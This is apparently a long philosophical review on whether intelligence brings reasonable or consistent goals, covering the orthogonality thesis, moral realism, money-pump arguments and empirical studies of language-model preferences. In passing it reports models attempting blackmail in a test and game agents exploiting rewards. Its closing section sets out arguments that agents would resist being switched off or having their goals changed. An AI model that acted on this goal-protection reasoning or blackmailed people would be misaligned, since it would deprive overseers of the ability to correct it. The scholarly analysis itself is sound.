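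Müller and Cannon think the usual warning about AI draws an arbitrary line between what a machine could and couldn't realise. They imagine a hugely improved AlphaGo. According to the warning, it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but never that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why a machine that can think about its electricity supply couldn't also think about whether its goal matters.

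A machine could think both about being turned off and about what matters, yet act only on the first thought because only that one helps it achieve its goal. The objection would be strong if the warning depended on the machine being unable to think certain thoughts, but the warning doesn't require that.

### Knowing what is right without caring

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent machine could consider any claim that a human can, including the claim that killing everyone would be wrong, but replies that it might not accept the claim. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström suggests that "better" means "leads to more wins" to a machine that cares only about Go. An intelligent machine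 would see that, in this sense, keeping a promise is not better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same.

That isn't what most people mean by "better", so he also considers meanings that don't depend on the machine's goal. Suppose an action is wrong if it breaks the Ten Commandments. The machine could easily work out that killing everyone would break them, but it would carry on because its goal is to win at Go, not to obey the commandments. The result is the same if "wrong" means "causes more suffering than pleasure". Similarly, a man can know which foods his neighbour's religion forbids and still eat them.

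Häggström defends the third of the four possibilities that Müller and Cannon list. He thinks a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals and might sometimes do so, but would rarely revise them, because its only standard for judging whether a different goal would be better is its current goal.

He suggests that people change their goals more readily because they don't know clearly what they want, so their flexibility would be a sign of confusion rather than greater intelligence. He thinks the humans closest to a machine's single-mindedness are people like the heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

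The addict is a doubtful example. Many addicts badly want to be rid of their craving because they also care about their health or their families. Most people care about several things and can use one to criticise another. Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. A machine with several final goals could do the same, so its openness to reasons may depend less on its intelligence than on how many final goals it has.

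The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did switch, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips, but to make them only until it found something worthier to do. He later admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he is trying to show. The answer also means that no counterexample could refute his view, because whenever a machine reasoned its way out of a goal, he could say that people had misdescribed the goal.

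In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, published in *Analysis*, the philosopher Leonard Dung defends the same distinction between knowing and caring. He argues that the orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence is independent of final goals, and that critics misread it as a claim that intelligence is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone alive and have no wish to act on their conclusions. Several models in Anthropic's blackmail test attempted blackmail, though they could presumably have explained why it is wrong.

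Dung also considers the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning may be entangled with other kinds of learning. Railton points to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, and suggests that agents may use the same capacity to learn to respond properly to evidence and to ethically important facts. If so, a machine that became generally intelligent would probably also acquire some moral sensitivity, which its engineers couldn't easily remove without damaging its other abilities.

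Dung replies that moral ability is different from moral motivation. This seems to miss Railton's point, which is about responsiveness. If a system regularly changes its behaviour when it notices that someone is in pain, it counts as caring about pain for the purpose of prediction. Whether broad intelligence tends to bring this responsiveness with it depends on how minds learn, so we can't settle the question by distinguishing two concepts. But Railton's evidence comes from human beings, who learn facts and manners from the same parents, so it is a weak guide to machines that learn in other ways.

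Dung offers two explanations of why people often seem to revise their final goals although a superintelligence might not. One is that people's real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This would make people more like the paperclip machine, but it also implies that friendship, justice and everything else people live for are only means to satisfying those drives, which is hard to believe.

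The other explanation is that training may fix an AI's goals through a process unrelated to its reasoning. Most leading AI systems go through reinforcement learning, in which engineers choose what to reward and the system learns to get more reward. Some video-game programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung takes their skill at this pointless task as some evidence that a system can learn to excel at almost any goal. He leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks whatever it was rewarded for. This gap is important because a program that can only play a video game can't evaluate whether moving in circles is worthwhile.

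### If there are truths about what is worth wanting

These replies rely on the idea that a mind could know what is right and remain unmoved. Some philosophers would reject that idea. *Moral realism* is the view that there are truths about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. A realist might argue that intelligence leads to reasonable goals like this:

1. There are truths about what is worth wanting.
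2. A mind that is good enough at discovering truths would discover these.
3. A mind that grasps such a truth is moved to act on it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent mind would want what is worth wanting.

Häggström calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all the claims are true, but accepts that if they are, most of his case against Müller and Cannon fails.

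#### Are there such truths?

Many philosophers take seriously the claim that such truths exist. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted moral realism or leaned towards it. The example of the man who ignores Tuesdays also supports realism. It is hard to believe that his choice is as good as anyone else's, and if it isn't, at least one truth about what is worth wanting doesn't depend on his desires.

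#### Would an intelligent mind discover them?

A moral realist can compare ethics with mathematics, where people discover truths without doing experiments. A machine that can prove new theorems might also discover moral truths by thinking. The paperclip maximiser would also have a practical reason to study ethics, since it would have to understand people very well to deceive them. It would be a little strange if it never applied what it learned to its own goal.

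But mathematicians nearly always agree about whether a proof is correct, while very clever moral philosophers have disagreed for centuries. Suppose one woman thinks she owes strangers as much as she owes her own children, and her sister thinks she owes them far less. If both became much more intelligent, each would probably remove the inconsistencies from her own view, but they might still disagree. Intelligence helps people make their moral beliefs consistent, but consistent beliefs can be false.

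Some of these truths may also be hard to grasp without the right experiences. The most plausible example is that agony is bad for the person who feels it. People learn this by being in pain. A machine that felt nothing might know it only in the way that someone blind from birth knows that fire engines are red.

#### Would it act on them?

*Moral internalism* is the view that moral beliefs move people to act. In its strong form, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily moved to do it. In the same survey, 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% preferred the opposite view. The realist's argument depends on both realism and internalism. The survey figures imply that at least 7% and at most 41% of metaethicists favour both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

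Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements move people who are psychologically normal or rational in practical matters, and a machine might be neither. Like Bostrom, many also allow that a stronger desire can override moral motivation.

Dung argues that even if strong internalism is true, that would not make a superintelligence moral. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well but feel no motivation to follow it. A professor of ethics, for example, might give excellent advice but not care about doing what is right. A strong internalist can accept that such a professor could exist, as long as she holds that he never sincerely judges anything to be wrong and only uses the word where other people would.

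Strong internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and it doesn't predict how an intelligent mind will behave. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could conclude that it hadn't been sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

To reassure anyone, the realist would need a different claim, that fully understanding why something is bad tends to change what a mind wants. People sometimes describe such changes, as when a man visits a slaughterhouse and never eats meat again. But he probably already disliked cruelty and had avoided thinking about where his dinner came from, so the visit connected a new fact to something he already cared about. It is much harder to find a clear case of someone who cared about nothing relevant and began to care purely because he understood.

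#### Would reasonable goals be safe?

Even if the realist's argument worked, the result might alarm people. Häggström describes a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A machine convinced of this would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by that standard, so people would die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and give up the rest of the accessible universe. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligence might come to accept those arguments.

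There may be a position between the realist's and Bostrom's. Häggström credits Armstrong with asking where a machine's goals could settle if it kept revising them. They could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the realist is right. There might instead be a limited number of stable sets of goals, some much better for people than others, in which case the goals engineers first gave a machine would affect which set it ended up with. Nobody knows how many such sets there are, or whether there are any.

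### Davidson on what it takes to have a mind

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued from the 1970s onwards that nothing can have beliefs and desires unless it is largely rational. If he is right, any machine with goals must be reasonable to some degree, whatever its goals and however intelligent it is.

He began with the problem of understanding another person. In one of his examples, two friends watch a ketch, a yacht with two masts, sail past. One of them calls it a yawl, a slightly different kind of boat. The speaker may have made a mistake about the boat, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from his friend. The friend can choose between these explanations only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about what is in front of him.

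The same problem arises with actions. If a woman drinks from a glass, she may be thirsty and think it holds water, or she may want to die and think it holds poison. Either combination of belief and desire would explain her action. To find the right one, an observer has to assume that most of her beliefs are true, that they mostly fit together, and that she acts sensibly in light of them. Philosophers call this assumption the *principle of charity*.

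Dennett's method of prediction also starts by treating the agent as rational. Davidson thought that such charity is more than a useful method for observers, because a belief is a belief only by virtue of its place in a pattern that largely makes sense. Suppose a man says that his umbrella is alive, that he has never owned one, and that he left it on the bus this morning, and everything else he says about umbrellas is equally confused. At some point he no longer counts as having strange beliefs about umbrellas, because nothing shows that he is thinking about umbrellas at all.

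Davidson knew that people deceive themselves and act against their better judgement. He thought we can recognise such lapses only because the rest of what the person thinks and does makes sense.

His argument is controversial, because a creature might have thoughts that nobody could ever interpret. Even if it is sound, it establishes very little of what people hope for when they expect an intelligent machine to be reasonable. It rules out a thoroughly irrational agent, whose apparent wants change at random from one second to the next, because such a thing wouldn't have wants at all, but it still allows for a consistent fanatic. For example, a man's only aim in life might be to drive every red-haired person out of his town. He knows where they live, what their houses are worth and which councillors take bribes. Nearly all of his beliefs are true, his plans are sound, and anyone can understand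 what he wants.

Davidson wrote that an interpreter tries to find other people consistent, mostly right and inclined to value what is good by the interpreter's own standards. The fanatic and the paperclip maximiser could still meet this standard, because most of their wants would be ordinary. The machine would want its factory not to burn down, its suppliers to deliver on time and its customers to pay. An interpreter who understood these wants would have good grounds for concluding that the machine also had one very strange final goal. The man who ignores Tuesdays meets Davidson's standard even more easily, since he is sensible about the other six days of the week.

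A machine that failed Davidson's test could still be harmful. Bostrom allows for powerful systems that have nothing much like beliefs or desires. Such a system might produce paperclips even though Davidson could deny that it wanted them.

### Intelligence and bias in people

*Myside bias* is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in a way that favours the opinions one already holds. In their 2013 review of the research, *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak conclude that the size of this bias "shows very little relation to intelligence".

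In one experiment, participants read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the people in the other car in a crash. When asked whether the United States should ban it, 78.4% said yes. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it really described, and only 51.4% said Germany should ban it. Some participants may have had better reasons than national bias for their answers, such as thinking that German traffic law was none of their business. But the gap was just as large among participants above the median in intelligence as among those below it.

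Other studies looked at opinions that suited people's habits or loyalties. Smokers, for example, were less likely than other people to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. The psychologists found this myside bias on 15 questions. When they split their large sample into a more able and a less able half, the more able half was not less biased on any of them.

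Most of these participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, and this tends to make any link with intelligence look weaker. Even so, it is surprising that several of the correlations were zero, because intelligence is related to nearly every other mental skill that psychologists measure. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* adds that several other well-known biases are also largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a question, so that nothing draws attention to the bias.

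Intelligence does help with other parts of rational thinking. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) gave 331 people tests of intelligence and of reasoning about logic and probability. One test checked for the common mistake of judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank clerk than a bank clerk. The correlation between general intelligence and rationality was 0.54, which suggests that they share about 29% (0.54 squared) of their variation. That is a strong link for psychology, but it still allows for many clever people who reason badly. The tests also left out myside bias and were much more about means than ends, so the result fits the idea that intelligence brings skill at choosing means.

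Myside bias is more closely related to responsiveness to reasons, though it is not the same thing. A smoker who plays down the danger of smoke is wrong about a fact, but his final goals may be sensible. Still, someone who reconsiders his life's work has to weigh the case against it fairly, and these studies suggest that a high IQ doesn't make people more likely to do this. The studies can't show whether the same is true of a machine, or of a mind far more intelligent than any student.

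Intelligence may make so little difference to myside bias because it helps people set aside their beliefs when told to, but doesn't make them more inclined to do so otherwise. In some experiments, researchers asked people whether a conclusion followed from its premises and told them to ignore whether the premises were true. For example, if everything people smoke is good for their health, and people smoke cigarettes, it follows that cigarettes are good for their health. More intelligent participants were better at setting aside what they knew about cigarettes. In the studies of myside bias, nobody told participants to set their opinions aside, and the more intelligent ones were no better at it. Burgoyne and colleagues quote a similar distinction between what people "are able to do and what they are inclined to do". If the same holds for machines, engineers who want a machine to consider criticism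 of its goals will have to train it to do so, and test whether it does so without being asked.

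## Whether more capable agents have more consistent preferences

A person who never listens to criticism of his goals can still be reasonable in the sense that his preferences are consistent with each other. *Preference coherence* is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. Many writers on AI expect it to grow with intelligence. They argue that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes money or effort, and that a clever agent would notice the waste and stop it. If they are right, we could infer something about how consistent a machine's preferences are just from knowing that it is intelligent, but not what those preferences are.

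### The axioms

Economists usually expect an agent's ranking of outcomes to be complete and transitive. A ranking is *complete* if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one to the other or values them equally. It is *transitive* if, whenever the agent prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it also prefers *x* to *z*.

If an agent's preferences over a list of outcomes have both properties, an observer can give each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Economists call such an assignment a *utility function*. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 300, 2 and 1, because only their order matters.

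The order isn't enough once there is risk, so in the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern added two conditions about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. *Independence* means that an agent that prefers one option to another still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead. *Continuity* means that if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, some gamble between *x* and *z* is better than getting *y* for certain, and another is worse.

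They proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if it always chooses the option with the highest *expected utility* under some utility function. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a woman's utility is 10 for a sunny week at the seaside, 6 for a week at home and 0 for a rainy week at the seaside. If the chance of sun is 70%, the trip has an expected utility of 7, so she goes. If the chance is 50%, the trip has an expected utility of 5, so she stays at home. She doesn't need to do this calculation, as long as she chooses as if she had.

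### The money pump

The theorem doesn't show that anyone who breaks its conditions is worse off. Philosophers use a money pump to argue for that. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a newly hired professor in 1955, whose dean has three contracts on his desk. Contract A would make the new hire a full professor at $5,000 a year, contract B would give him a lower rank at $5,500, and contract C would give him the lowest rank at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title.

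The professor holds contract A, and the dean offers him a series of swaps at a dollar each:

1. He prefers C to A, so he pays a dollar and takes C.
2. He prefers B to C, so he pays a dollar and takes B.
3. He prefers A to B, so he pays a dollar and takes A.

He now has the contract he started with and is three dollars poorer. If he had foreseen all three offers, he could have refused the first, but then he would have kept a contract he likes less than the one he was offered.

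Gustafsson defends each of the four conditions with arguments of this kind. People who write about AI have drawn a prediction from them:

1. An agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser will sometimes follow a plan when another plan open to it was better by its own standards.
2. A sufficiently capable agent won't do that.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will act like an expected utility maximiser.

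In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah describes a version of the argument for consistency that resembles Vinge's principle. If people could spot an inconsistency in a superintelligent machine, the machine could spot it too and would presumably have corrected it, so it should at least look consistent to us. Some writers then add that such a machine would pursue its goals relentlessly, gather resources and resist being switched off.

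### Does any behaviour fit some ranking?

Shah objects to that last addition because any behaviour maximises some utility function. To construct one, he assigns a utility of 1 to the action the agent would in fact take after everything that has happened so far, and 0 to any other action. Even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches at random maximises a function built this way. So an observer who knows only that a machine maximises some utility function can't infer that it will gather resources.

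The professor with the three contracts may be no more inconsistent than the robot. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the case of a traveller who pays an airline to fly to Paris and pays it again to fly home. She ends up where she began with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to see Paris. The professor may likewise enjoy an afternoon of signing contracts and think it worth three dollars. The swaps are a mistake only if he cares about which contract he ends up with and how much money he has.

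Grace accepts this logic but thinks Shah's conclusion is weaker than people take it to be, because a behaviour that is possible for a consistent agent isn't necessarily likely. She also argues that the agent's actual preferences matter, not the ones an observer could invent to make its behaviour look consistent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to settle the argument and will probably drive off.

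She applies this to a software assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It might want that sequence of purchases. But if it cares about its owner's money and the quality of the membership, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. The assistant then has a reason to change, if it can notice the problem, and its makers have a reason to change it. A rival assistant without the fault would also have an advantage.

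She expects such repairs to leave the agent wanting roughly what it wanted before. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something unrelated. It will also get more done, because its choices will no longer work against each other.

Grace's reply seems right for an agent that already cares about results, and training can make an agent care about them. If engineers reward a delivery robot for parcels delivered, a version that drives in circles gets less reward, and training will tend to remove the habit whether or not some strange utility function would rate driving in circles as the best behaviour. But an observer then has to know what the engineers rewarded. Grace also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and that it can't be overwhelming, since hundreds of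 thousands of years of it haven't made humans consistent.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step of the prediction. He points out that an agent can lack a preference between two things without valuing them equally. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job as a surgeon and a place in an orchestra. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 a year from the hospital would settle it. She would probably still be torn, which means she has a *preferential gap*. Completeness rules out such gaps, so she can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser.

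A money pump can exploit people like her. Someone offers her the surgical post with the extra $100. She can turn it down for the orchestra because she doesn't prefer the post. She can then give up the orchestra for the same post without the $100. If she does both, she ends up with something worse than what she first turned down.

Her preferences didn't require her to make the second swap, though. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, she stays with the orchestra when she is offered the lower-paid post. That is consistent with her preferences, since she never preferred that post to the orchestra.

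If her preferences are transitive and she knows what is coming, the policy will never make her choose the worse of two later options. Suppose she gives up A and then has to choose between B and C. She prefers B to C, but the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. Since her preferences are transitive, C must be worse than A as well. Everything she could get by giving up A was therefore worse than A, so if she had known what was coming, she would have kept A.

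The reply in *Why Not Subagents?* treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members each maximise their own utility. John Wentworth had argued that nobody could exploit such a committee, even though it wasn't a utility maximiser. He later accepted Nate Soares's objection that the members would fill the gaps by making contracts with each other.

Suppose a charity has two trustees, one who cares only about giving children books and one who cares only about giving them meals. Each can veto any change. One proposal would add 1,000 meals and cost ten books, and another would add 1,000 books and cost ten meals. If the trustees vote on the proposals separately, each will veto the one that goes against their goal. If they sign a contract to accept both, the charity gains 990 books and 990 meals. Trustees who make every bargain of this kind will end up trading books against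 meals at a steady rate, as a single agent with a complete ranking of outcomes would.

Thornley answered in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* that the reply covers only one way for an agent with gaps to decide: refusing any trade that some member of the committee dislikes. He agrees that this rule is bad, since the woman would refuse to swap the surgical post for the orchestra even if she could then swap the orchestra for a better-paid surgical post. She could instead compare whole plans in advance and reject any plan whose result she likes less than another's. She would then avoid both traps and could stay torn between medicine and music.

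Thornley's argument seems stronger. The threat of exploitation gives a capable agent a good reason to eliminate circular preferences, at least when it cares about results, but a much weaker reason to eliminate gaps. Gaps also make an agent harder to predict. An observer who understood the woman perfectly still couldn't say which career she would choose. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions also assume completeness, so an agent with gaps might not have to meet some of those conditions either.

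### Forced choices by language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the preferences of language models become more consistent as the models become more capable. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models, 18 of them open-source, two outcomes at a time, asked which they would prefer, and told them to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order reversed, since models may favour whichever option comes first.

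A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as varying around an average. They then looked for the averages and spreads that best matched the model's choices. In their formula, the probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance around that average, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the result into a probability. If the parrot's average is 1 higher than that of some other outcome and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose the parrot half the time.

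Mazeika and colleagues then checked how well the fitted utilities matched the models' preferences in a test set. The match improved steadily with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that they used as a measure of capability. More capable models also gave more decisive answers and had fewer circular preferences like the professor's. For the largest models, preferences were circular in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Random answers would be circular 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about three outcomes are circular.

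The more capable models also came closer to the von Neumann–Morgenstern pattern for lotteries. The utility the researchers fitted to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by probability.

These results are limited to hypothetical choices between fixed options. In a further test, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. A ranking based on forced choices was therefore a useful but limited guide to a model's open-ended answers.

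The format also can't detect preferential gaps. A model that had to answer "A" or "B" couldn't report that it was torn. If it chose each option half the time, it might have been indifferent or had such a gap. To tell which, the researchers would have to improve one option slightly and ask again.

### Improving the options step by step

In *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar did something similar, but looked for inconsistency in general rather than for gaps. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a ladder of seven versions of each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. One ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders.

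They then compared every step of each ladder with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. For each ladder and statement, this gave seven figures showing how often the model chose each step over the statement. Suppose a model chose the worst generator over the parrot in 2 of 20 trials, and the better ones in 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18. The figures never fall, so the curve passes. If the fifth figure were 9 instead of 13, the curve would fail, because the model would have chosen a better generator less often than a worse one.

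The main score is the percentage of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall. A single reversal anywhere in the seven steps makes the whole curve fail, so the score is not the percentage of choices that were consistent. The average over 16 set-ups was 59.5%. Six models took the test both with reasoning, where they worked through the question in writing first, and without it, where they answered at once.

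| Model | Curves with no reversal, without reasoning | Curves with no reversal, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made a bigger difference than size among the three GPT-5.4 models. Nano, the smallest, did better with reasoning than the full-sized model did without it. Mini beat the full-sized model both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model's preferences more consistent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, passed on 60.0% of curves without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with it.

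Outside the GPT-5.4 family, though, reasoning made Claude and Nemotron only a few points more consistent and made GLM-4.5 less consistent. So reasoning can make a model's preferences more consistent, but it may not do so in general.

The models failed despite being able to identify the better step. When asked to compare the steps of a ladder directly, GPT-5.4 with reasoning chose the better one 99.4% of the time, yet 41.4% of its curves contained a reversal. This is like a shopper who always says a good generator is better than a mediocre one, but is more willing to give up a parrot for the mediocre one.

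The score can err in either direction, and it can be too harsh on close calls. If a model were equally likely to choose either option at two neighbouring steps, and its answers were independent, the second figure would be lower than the first about 44% of the time by chance. This probably explains only some of the failures, because the models usually gave the same answer in nearly all 20 trials.

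The score can also be too high, because a flat curve passes. A model that always answered "A" would choose every step exactly half the time, because the researchers reversed the order in half the trials, and it would score 100% without having preferences about the outcomes. Every model for which the researchers report direct comparisons picked the better step at least 90% of the time, so none of them was like that. But Claude Opus 4.6's average curve was nearly flat, and it had fewer curves with a clear trend than any other model. Its score may be high partly because some comparisons were so one-sided that improving the option made no difference.

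Ajayi and colleagues also ran two less strict tests. The models' figures closely fitted a smooth curve that never falls, and in about 95% of ladders, knowing the step helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. The models therefore tended to prefer better versions, but not reliably at every step. Consistency also varied by subject. Claude with reasoning passed on every curve about life and species but on only 47% of those about religion, which the researchers suggest may reflect disagreement in the text it learned from. However, only one ladder was about religion, so its wording could easily explain that figure.

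Both studies can be right, because a model may rank a fixed list of outcomes with few circular preferences and still respond unevenly when someone varies one of the outcomes. Migliarini and colleagues found a similar weakness in models, which reversed their judgement of the same software upgrade depending on which side they were on. But the later study does undermine the idea that consistency simply comes with capability.

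Consistency may come from training rather than capability. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, discuss both studies and expect models to become more consistent, partly because developers now train for it directly. Some train models to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. If that works, a future model's consistency will be evidence of what its developers wanted as well as of how capable it is. Even then, a model with consistent preferences might behave unsteadily over a long session or make different mistakes each time it attempts a task. Researchers measure both kinds of variation separately from preferences.

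### Consistency in people

Human beings are the most intelligent agents anyone has studied at length, and they break the conditions in predictable ways. Grace mentions the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais. It involves two choices:

- **First choice:** $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
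- **Second choice:** an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function fits both answers. Let *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who takes the certain million must have

*u*(1) > 0.89*u*(1) + 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0), so 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0).

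Someone who takes the chance of $5 million in the second choice must have

0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0), so 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1).

The two results contradict each other. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, gave the inconsistent pair of answers, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake and changed one of them. Other people understand the algebra but keep both answers because they would hate to lose a guaranteed million. Savage and these people are all intelligent enough to see the conflict, but they disagree about whether to give up the preference or the axiom.

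*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) measured how consistent the choices of about 1,200 Dutch adults were. Each participant decided 25 times how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that they were equally likely to receive the contents of either. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time. Participants were inconsistent if, for example, they chose division A when division B would have cost less, and later chose B when A would have cost less.

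The researchers scored each person by how much the budgets would have to shrink before such contradictions disappeared. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and the average was about 0.88. People with more education and higher incomes tended to score higher, and older people tended to score lower, though scores varied a lot within every group. A person who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth on average.

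This is some evidence that more capable people tend to be more consistent. But education is only a rough measure of intelligence, and the link with wealth may be due to a narrower skill at handling money.

A high score didn't guarantee sensible choices either. Someone who always put the whole budget into the first account, even when the second paid far more, would be perfectly consistent. His choices would fit a utility function that gave no weight to the second account, even though he was equally likely to receive either.

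### What a consistent agent wants

Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, could also satisfy all four conditions. On Monday he might rank every possible week by how much pain it contains on days other than Tuesday, and treat risks as the theorem requires. A paperclip maximiser could be more consistent than any human, because it ranks outcomes only by the number of paperclips.

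Mazeika and colleagues found that a fairly consistent ranking can also include preferences its developers probably never intended. From GPT-4o's forced choices, they calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They could find this apparent preference only by asking about particular outcomes, and they note that GPT-4o might deny it if asked directly. The figure comes from curves fitted to hypothetical questions, so it is a poor basis for predicting what GPT-4o would do in a hospital.

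Consistency helps an observer predict an agent's choices from earlier ones. If the agent chose A over B and B over C, the observer can predict that it will choose A over C. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion possible patterns of choice. Only about 3.6 million of these are consistent, meaning that they rank the outcomes from best to worst without going in circles. Knowing that an agent is consistent therefore rules out all but about one pattern in ten million, even before the observer sees it choose. But if the outcomes include a world full of people and a world full of paperclips, half of the remaining rankings place the world of paperclips above the world of people.

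## Whether an intelligent agent would keep its final goals

An observer who has worked out what an agent wants can rely on that knowledge only while the agent goes on wanting it. Bostrom thinks most intelligent agents would have a reason to protect their final goals from change, which he calls *goal-content integrity*. The argument goes like this:

1. An agent judges its options, including any change to its final goals, by the final goals it has now.
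2. If those goals changed, the agent would later work towards the new ones and do less for the present ones.
3. So by its present goals, a change usually looks worse than no change.
4. So the agent will usually avoid changing its final goals and try to stop anyone else from changing them.

On the discussion site LessWrong, erratio gives the example of Gandhi as a perfect pacifist who is offered a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him but leave his other values unchanged. He might feel no guilt after taking it, but he refuses because he judges the pill by his current values.

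The post also describes a case in which only Gandhi could kill a researcher who is about to finish a dangerous AI. Whether he should take the pill depends on exactly what he wants. His present goal may give him a reason to take it if he wants as few people as possible to come to harm, but gives him a reason to refuse if he wants never to harm anyone himself.

Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, because an agent will drop an instrumental goal whenever it finds a better way to achieve its final ones. He thinks keeping the same final goals could matter more to a software agent than survival. A program that can copy itself might accept losing one copy if the others carried on the same work.

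*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a version of the argument for an idealised agent that rewrites itself only if the new version scores strictly higher by its present utility function. Such an agent never chooses to rewrite that function. But the proof assumes the first step of the argument, and an agent could work differently. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) contrasts agents that judge the future by their present utility function with "hedonistic" agents, which use the utility function they would have after changing it. A hedonistic agent has a reason to adopt a goal that is very easy to achieve.

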